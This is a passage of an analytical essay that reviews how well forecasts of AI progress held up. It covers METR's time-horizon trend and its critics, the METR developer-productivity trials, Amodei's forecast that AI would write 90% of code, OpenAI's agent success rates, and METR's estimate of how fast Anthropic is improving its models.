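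Part of the gap comes from comparing models with different people, since a company's own researchers are faster at their work than METR's contractors. Naam accepts that this could account for as much as a factor of ten, which leaves a factor of three or four. The benchmark figures in his comparison are also extrapolations from a capability index, which adds further error. His claim that a 27-hour horizon doesn't let anyone hand a model 27 hours of ordinary work is better supported. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from her organisation, Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

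### Whose time counts

Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". METR's own data show how much the choice of people matters. On some real repairs from METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. AI agents did about as well on these repairs as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

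A time horizon is therefore relative to the people who were timed. If METR had timed people who were ten times faster throughout, every horizon would be ten times shorter, but the doubling time would not change. The AI of November 2026 would have a horizon of 2.7 hours. Forecast dates would be 3.3 doublings later, which is nearly two years at the original pace and one year at the latest pace.

The doubling time does change if the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers depends on the length of the task. Suppose familiarity with a project makes maintainers 5 times faster on one-hour tasks and 18 times faster on 27-hour tasks. A horizon that grew from 1 hour to 27 hours in contractors' time would then have grown from 12 minutes to 90 minutes in maintainers' time. If that growth took 21 months, the doubling time would be about seven months in maintainers' time instead of four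 and a half. These numbers are invented, but this kind of error does happen. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over a similar period. The SWE-bench task lengths were estimated by people rather than timed, and the estimates were especially low for the easiest tasks. This made the weaker models look worse and progress look faster.

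Other choices in the analysis seem to affect mainly how long the horizons are, rather than how fast they grow. A reanalysis in November 2026 changed the doubling times by less than 10% but the horizons by a factor of about two. That difference matters a good deal to someone deciding what to delegate to an AI today, but it shifts a forecast by one doubling, or three to seven months. The critics of METR's sample have therefore shown that the horizons are imprecise, but their case against the trend is weaker.

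### Does time measure difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but reject measuring their difficulty in hours. One of the tasks is to write a program that matches payments made in different currencies and time zones without counting any of them twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. Reading the rules, handling the special cases and working through the reasoning all add to that time. Another task might take as long because it requires one deep idea or a lot of typing, and there is no obvious reason why these tasks should be equally hard for an AI.

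How long a task takes people predicts AI success fairly well on average, but poorly for individual tasks. Across the models in the first study, the logarithm of a task's length accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. METR also examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decides most of these cases.

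The average may be enough for forecasting as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. But if a new task set includes, for example, more of the long tasks that AI can do easily, the measured horizon rises without any progress in AI.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend comes partly from METR's method. METR assumes that a model's success rate falls smoothly with the logarithm of task length, and under that assumption, a model that solves one more task than its predecessor is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. METR also tends to measure models it expects to set records, and to test them on the kind of task developers are trying to make their models better at.

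The objection is partly right, because the spread of task lengths does affect the shape of the trend. If a test has ten tasks at each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and each new model solves about ten more than the last, the horizon doubles with each model even though the number of solved tasks rises linearly. But the spread doesn't determine how soon models will solve the next ten. If models had stopped improving, or had needed a year for each step instead of a few months, METR's method would have shown it. The spread also couldn't make the doubling time shrink from seven months to less than four.

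METR's choice of an exponential is also open to question. METR compared it with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. It rejects S-shaped curves because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and until it does, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. These are good reasons to summarise past growth with an exponential, but they don't show how long exponential growth will continue.

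### Tests of judgement

All these horizons come from tasks that a computer can grade. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, models had to design a new evaluation of AI in one test, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

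METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with the second rating unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. Either way, the models improved, but they were much weaker at designing evaluations than at coding. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

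This difference is to be expected if checkable answers drive progress, because finding out whether an evaluation was well designed may take weeks and several experts. The difficulty of checking also makes progress hard to measure. Human graders are slow and disagree with each other, and a doubling time can't be calculated from a change in rating from "clearly below" to "borderline above". Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

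METR has also begun to look for AI's effects on research directly, inside AI companies. The public version of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

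## Forecasts of how much AI would speed up programmers

Timing programmers with and without AI is a more direct way to find out whether it helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues did this for METR in the first half of 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They also asked economists, machine-learning experts and the programmers themselves to forecast the result. Each group expected AI to save a good deal of time, but the programmers took longer with it.

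### The trial

The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they already knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split the larger ones into pieces of about two hours where possible. They then estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. This order matters because some earlier researchers had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can increase both without anyone getting more done.

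When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was forbidden, they could not even use AI autocomplete. They recorded their screens and reported the minutes they actively worked on each task, including any corrections after another developer reviewed the code. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

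| Source | Change in time with AI | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 34 economists | −39% | 1.64 times |
| Forecast of 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 times |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 times |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 times |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 times |

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, and even 2% longer is far from any of the forecasts. With AI, the tasks took nearly twice as long as the experts' forecasts implied.

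### From times to percentages

The change in the table is

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S is a speed-up and a positive S is a slowdown. The same change is a different percentage when measured in time than in speed. Someone who takes 45 minutes to do a job that used to take an hour has cut the time by 25% but works 33% faster. If the job takes about 71 minutes instead, the time has gone up by 19% and the speed has fallen by 16%.

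Dividing the raw averages gives a slowdown of 34%, much larger than the published 19%. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were somewhat harder. The developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Correcting for that difference alone reduces the 34% to about 22%. Becker and colleagues made the correction by fitting a formula to all the tasks:

ln T = α + β·A + δ·ln F + ε

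T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it was forbidden, and ε is the variation the formula does not explain. For tasks with the same forecast, the proportional change in time from allowing AI is e^β − 1. A slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

### What the developers could and couldn't judge

The developers reported their working time accurately. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their own reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they expected smaller savings.

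The developers misjudged the overall effect by about 40 percentage points. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had made the opposite mistake, getting the overall pace of AI about right but the order of the milestones mostly wrong. The developers' error is understandable, because a programmer who has just finished a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Asking people how much faster AI makes them is therefore a poor way to check a forecast, especially one they made themselves.

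### Explaining the slowdown

It is odd that access to AI slowed the developers down, since they were free to ignore it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way on the other ten. They warn that 246 tasks are too few to compare small groups reliably.

The first of the five is overoptimism. Developers who think a tool saves time will keep using it even when it doesn't. Some may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial.

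There is moderate evidence that developers' familiarity with the code contributed to the slowdown. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best and on those for which they needed little documentation. One developer thought AI had saved three hours on a job involving an unfamiliar tool. Developers also relied on unwritten knowledge about their projects that the AI lacked, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay.

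The other two explanations are the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability, which slowed the developers down because the projects had high standards. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes the AI in Cursor suggested. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. The evidence that standards mattered is weaker than the evidence on familiarity, because it comes from how the developers worked rather than from a comparison with less demanding projects.

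Becker and colleagues mostly ruled out flaws in the experiment. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Those who completed every assigned task were 21% slower. Cheating was rare, and most of the models were among the best available when the developers did the work, mainly in February and March 2025.

It is less clear whether practice would have helped. The only developer initially known to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor worked faster with AI, which could suggest that the others hadn't learned to use it. A second developer later told the researchers that he had more than 100 hours' experience, and AI had slowed him down. Including him reduces the experienced group's speed-up from about 25% to roughly zero.

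The trial had only 16 developers, so it can't establish how AI affected programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues don't claim that it does. Newcomers to a project, or people starting one from scratch, may well have worked faster with the same tools. These limits don't excuse the experts' forecasts, because METR had described the projects and trial design to them in detail and asked them to predict this particular result.

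### Why the forecasts had the wrong sign

The forecasters had reason to be optimistic. Six earlier studies listed by Becker and colleagues had found gains of 21% to 65% in speed or output, and the experts' forecasts, equivalent to working 61% to 64% faster, were near the top of that range. But none of those studies combined real tasks, experienced developers and a measure of success fixed in advance. The experts seem to have started from a base rate that didn't apply.

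Benchmark scores also wrongly suggested that AI would speed up the programmers in the trial. People forecasting SWE-bench Verified scores at about the same time correctly expected a large rise, and were off by ten points or less. The forecasts for the trial were off by 43 to 58 points, and predicted a speedup when AI slowed the programmers down. It was therefore much easier to predict how much AI would improve at test tasks than how it would affect these programmers.

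Some of the information needed for a better forecast was already public. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had published a 50-minute time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on how long tasks took contractors. They also found that maintainers could be 5 to 18 times faster, which made the horizon only 3 to 10 minutes in maintainers' time, far shorter than the roughly two-hour tasks in the trial.

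From that calculation, a forecaster could have concluded that the AI was unlikely to finish these tasks alone. Agents could often write the core of a solution but left out tests or documentation, a problem METR later studied in code fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. But a tool that can't finish a task may still help with parts of it, so to predict a slowdown, a forecaster also had to foresee that skilled developers would keep using AI where it made their work take longer.

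### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The original developers' forecast of a 24% saving falls inside the returning group's interval, so it may have been roughly right for the tools of late 2025, though it was wrong for the tools they used in the original study. But in February, METR (2026) described the results as only very weak evidence of how much the effect had changed.

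The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

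Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15.5. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, it will show no speedup. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason.

The results in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) fit this account. The speed-up was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to withhold.

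Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they could work on something else while the agent ran.

The sign of the returning developers' result has caused confusion. METR's post calls it a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means time saved. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", which would be true only if the 18% were another slowdown.

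### When AI changes the choice of tasks

Developers with AI also take on different work, which makes "how much faster" ambiguous. A METR note (May 2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still divides the day equally, the engineer finishes four documents and eight code changes.

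With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a speedup of 50%. A third measure is how much more valuable the day's work has become. If value is the square root of documents times changes, as METR assumes for illustration, it rises from √16 to √32, or by 41%. The three measures differ more when AI has a larger effect on one kind of task, such as when a code change that used to take five hours takes one.

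| Measure of the gain | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Increase in value | 41% | 124% |
| Time saved on the new tasks | 50% | 200% |

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this ordering, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. The ordering also depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task. The first trial gives good reason to doubt that they do, so the order could differ in practice.

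METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. Counting those days as time saved would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the effect of AI on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Two of the people who reported very large gains had published work that METR could inspect, and METR judged both claims overstated. Only about 2% of the people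 METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

A programmer's gains can also create work for others. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but code-review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than those gains. Neither METR trial counted the time other people spent reviewing the code.

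### A fixed task and two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, run in November, whose design avoids some of these problems. All participants had the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

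Participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and nobody had to work without it. But there was only one task, and it suited AI well because a computer can measure a script's running time. The result also doesn't mean that the Fable 5 group achieved 1.8 times as much in eight hours, because the easiest improvements usually come first. Speeding up one script is also very different from speeding up a whole company's research, which METR has assessed separately at Anthropic.

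The pilot compares one AI model with another, so it can't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI, which is what the forecasters in 2025 tried to predict. METR has suggested that more programmers might agree to work without AI if experiments were shorter and more intensive, possibly with higher pay.

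## The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, while METR's first trial was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would soon be writing 90% of the code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months", he said, according to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that a year from then "we may be in a world" where AI wrote "essentially all of the code".

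The first deadline therefore fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026. The second forecast is much weaker because "may be" gives no probability and is consistent with almost any outcome.

Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what the program should do, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to other people's and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while they still had these tasks, and eventually to take over the tasks as well. Press reports gave more weight to the 90% figure. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code produced anywhere and wrote that such a change could eliminate thousands of jobs.

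### When the dates passed

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He said people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei said that was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

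These statements are hard to reconcile with a forecast of 90%. At 70%, people still write three times as much of the code as they do at 90%. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* collected the quotations and concluded that the forecast was wrong even for Anthropic. It estimated that AI wrote about half the lines that engineers merged (added to code that colleagues use or the company deploys). Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The estimate is rough because it rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. Redwood Research urged the company to publish a proper figure.

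Redwood Research read the forecast as a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months. That gives it a Brier score of 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. But the timing may have been only slightly off, since Redwood Research expected Anthropic to take 9 to 15 months, reaching 90% between December 2025 and June 2026.

Other companies were further behind. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Google's share rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said the share was 20% to 30% in some projects. Meta aimed for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of that year.

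There is no comparable count for all the world's programmers. But Google, which builds its own models and has strong reason to use them, was still at 75% thirteen months after the forecast, so programming as a whole can't plausibly have reached 90% in six months, or "essentially all" in twelve. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such claims, graded the 90% forecast "False in the relevant sense" and objected to counting lines at all.

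### Lines of code and amounts of work

The objection to counting lines is a good one. Suppose an engineer merges 100 lines a day. AI takes over 80 of them and also writes 100 lines for a dashboard that nobody would otherwise have built. AI now writes 90% of the lines, although it does only 80% of the old work. The share also depends on which code counts. Redwood Research thought that AI's share at Anthropic in late 2025 would have been closer to 90% than to 50% if the count had included every useful line, even in scripts run once and thrown away.

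AI can also write a large share of the code while making engineers only modestly faster. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's day and AI does nine-tenths of it instantly, the day's work takes 64% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Redwood Research guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive. A reader objected that the gain should be at least fourfold unless standards had fallen, because good companies review code before merging it. That would follow if writing code were most of the job, but according to Boonstra (2026), a Google engineer, the bottleneck there has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

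Autocomplete also makes it hard to say how much code AI writes, since a programmer may start a line that the software finishes. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own coding-agent projects within 12 to 18 months, and added that he didn't mean autocomplete. He also specified whose code he meant, which makes his forecast much easier to grade than Amodei's.

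By October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was calling the company's 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influenced every part of the code its engineers touched. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that he preferred to cite a one-third fall in rollbacks, in which engineers restore an older version after something goes wrong.

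Google DeepMind published figures that month on AI-written code and human involvement in it, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarises in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the production code. In September, agents handled 11.9% of code changes almost entirely by themselves, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so needed a person to steer the agent or contribute directly, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, and people reviewed every change before release.

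The two percentages are compatible because one is a share of code and the other is a share of changes. If agents make 12 of 100 equally long changes alone and write 72% of the lines in the other 88, AI writes about 75% of all the lines. A change written entirely by AI still belongs to the 88 if an engineer had to tell the agent what to try next.

Amodei had said that programmers would still direct the work, so the 88% is evidence against only the common reading of his forecast, in which a programmer whose code is 90% AI-written has little left to do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end speedup in the company's AI research, even with AI writing most of the code.

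Anthropic has also begun to measure how much work AI does instead of how many lines of code it writes. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. "Led" means it could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without supervision.

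### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

The most detailed published figures on the work people give to agents are OpenAI's. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 35% of those for launching them and 25% of those for writing the code that serves models to users. They completed 72% of tasks for answering technical questions and 29% of those for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents were therefore worst at some kinds of programming, the field Amodei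 had expected them to take over first.

In a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had explained how it estimates success. An AI agent classified researchers' tasks as successes or failures. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and sorted the rest by how long a person would probably have needed. In the September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI revised the method for November.

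Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The classifier may also overcount successes, since work that looks finished can hide serious mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions this problem.

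A bigger problem is that researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They presumably keep back work they expect an agent to botch, so the rate for all research tasks would be lower. Their choices also change over time, and OpenAI warns that this may explain part of the rise. Suppose agents always complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring goes from a fifth of the tasks to three-fifths, the overall rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

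A change in the mix of tasks may have raised the success rate. OpenAI reported a notable increase between January and August in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the rate. The changing mix probably can't account for the whole rise, because even the lowest published rate for any kind of work, 25%, is above the March average of 23% for two-to-four-hour tasks. This comparison is loose, since the rates by kind of work presumably include tasks of other lengths.

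### Minutes or hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these figures, and similar ones from Google, to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also estimated the task lengths that benchmarks imply, using models' scores on a capability index. Each rise of about five points on that index has gone with a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his other estimates.

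OpenAI's two success rates for each month allow a rough check. The table shows the results of fitting METR's S-shaped curve to them. The fit assumes task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at which the curve gives 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
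| Length at which the curve gives 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October curve also reaches 80% success at about 16 minutes, although Naam adjusted the success rates upwards before getting his figure. The gap is much smaller at 50% success, where METR's longest horizon for public models in November, 27 hours, is about 12 times OpenAI's two and a quarter hours.

Part of that gap comes from whose time is counted. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers on some repairs. A difference of that size could explain the whole gap at 50% success, but not a gap of 33 or 41 times. The difference may explain less, because OpenAI doesn't say whether its estimates of human time describe an expert who knows the code or a more typical programmer.

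Bad requests matter more at the 80% success threshold. Some of researchers' requests are ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the agent's tools break, whereas METR removes confusing or faulty tasks. If 15% of requests are impossible to complete, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to allow for this, and he reports that its uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions. Errors in the estimated times would also shorten the 80% horizon, because some tasks estimated at 15 minutes would really take three hours.

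The evidence for a large gap is fairly strong, but the evidence for Naam's other claim, that the gap is growing quickly, is weaker. In the table, OpenAI's 80% horizon rises by only about 30% in seven months, which supports the claim. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6 times, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because they lie far below the two-to-eight-hour range that the data cover. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have moved by less than ten minutes.

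METR had warned readers to expect a gap. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their absolute measurements might be off by a factor of ten, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Lee adds that workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks, and that people may change their goals halfway through or disagree about how well the work was done. The trend can still be useful for forecasting, because even a constant 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace.

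### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast an AI assistant at the level of a research intern for September 2026 and a more capable researcher for March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

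The definition doesn't set a minimum success rate, and it allows human help. OpenAI's published rates stop at eight-hour tasks. Extending the October curve to 24 hours, or three working days, gives an unaided success rate of about 17%. An occasional success on a three-day task would meet a lenient reading of the definition, but few people would describe an intern who failed five times in six as dependable. Human direction would raise the rate by an unknown amount.

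Some press coverage made the achievement sound larger. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its researchers worked. OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, which was 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and that total counts time spent on work that failed.

OpenAI's internal surveys provide better evidence. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a larger survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. These were hypothetical choices by company employees, but they suggest that many researchers valued the agents at least as much as they would an intern.

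OpenAI set this target, built the system, chose the measurements and announced the result. It could also move staff and computing power to the project if the work fell behind, so meeting the deadline is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a correct prediction by an outsider. Amodei also had some control over whether his forecast came true, at least at Anthropic. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's engineers may use Claude partly to learn how to get more out of it and to test their own product, which would raise AI's share of the code whether or not it saves them time.

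## Whether the speed-up of 2026 was foreseen

If AI does a growing share of AI research, progress should speed up, and a forecast that extends the old rate will be too low. To notice the speed-up, forecasters need a scale that can still measure progress after individual benchmarks saturate.

### How to detect a change of pace

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the S-shaped formula of Ho and colleagues. Rearranging that formula turns a benchmark score into the AI's capability C, given the benchmark's difficulty D and its slope α, which is steeper when the tasks are all about equally hard:

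C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The easy one has a difficulty of 0 and the hard one a difficulty of 5.

| Model released | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 88% | 5% | 2 |
| January 2025 | 98% | 27% | 4 |
| July 2025 | 99.8% | 73% | 6 |

Capability rose by 2 units in the first year and by another 2 in the next six months, which is twice the pace, even though progress seems to have almost stopped on the easy benchmark.

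This result depends heavily on the slope. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the scores of 27% and 73% would put its difficulty at 4.5 and the newest model's capability at 5, and the pace would not have changed. The oldest model's score on the hard benchmark could show which slope is right, since it should be 5% with a slope of 1 and less than 1% with a slope of 2. The method therefore needs many models tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with scores on three or fewer. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65.

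They also simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the doubling within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm should raise that chance only to about 40%, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38).

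In the real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the leading models' rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Someone who had extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because reasoning models arrived.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic invited METR to look for a newer speed-up in the company's own data. METR's staff worked at Anthropic until 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal figures on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

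METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Most of the numbers METR could publish come from Anthropic's own version of the capability index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
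| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models on the index | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the noise in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how difficulty varies among tasks gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

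The estimate also relies on three models that Anthropic has not released. They finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could start using it. It used Anthropic's records of the models' scores and did not ask to try the models itself. Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

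Anthropic cut the best evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. That may be a good reason, but the cuts mean outsiders can check only the weaker part of METR's case. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

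### How much of it came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. If so, something else must have sped up a great deal. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise the leading models' capability by about 0.3 units a year, equivalent to needing a sixth as much computation each year for the same result. The leading models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so growing computation presumably accounted for the other 0.25.

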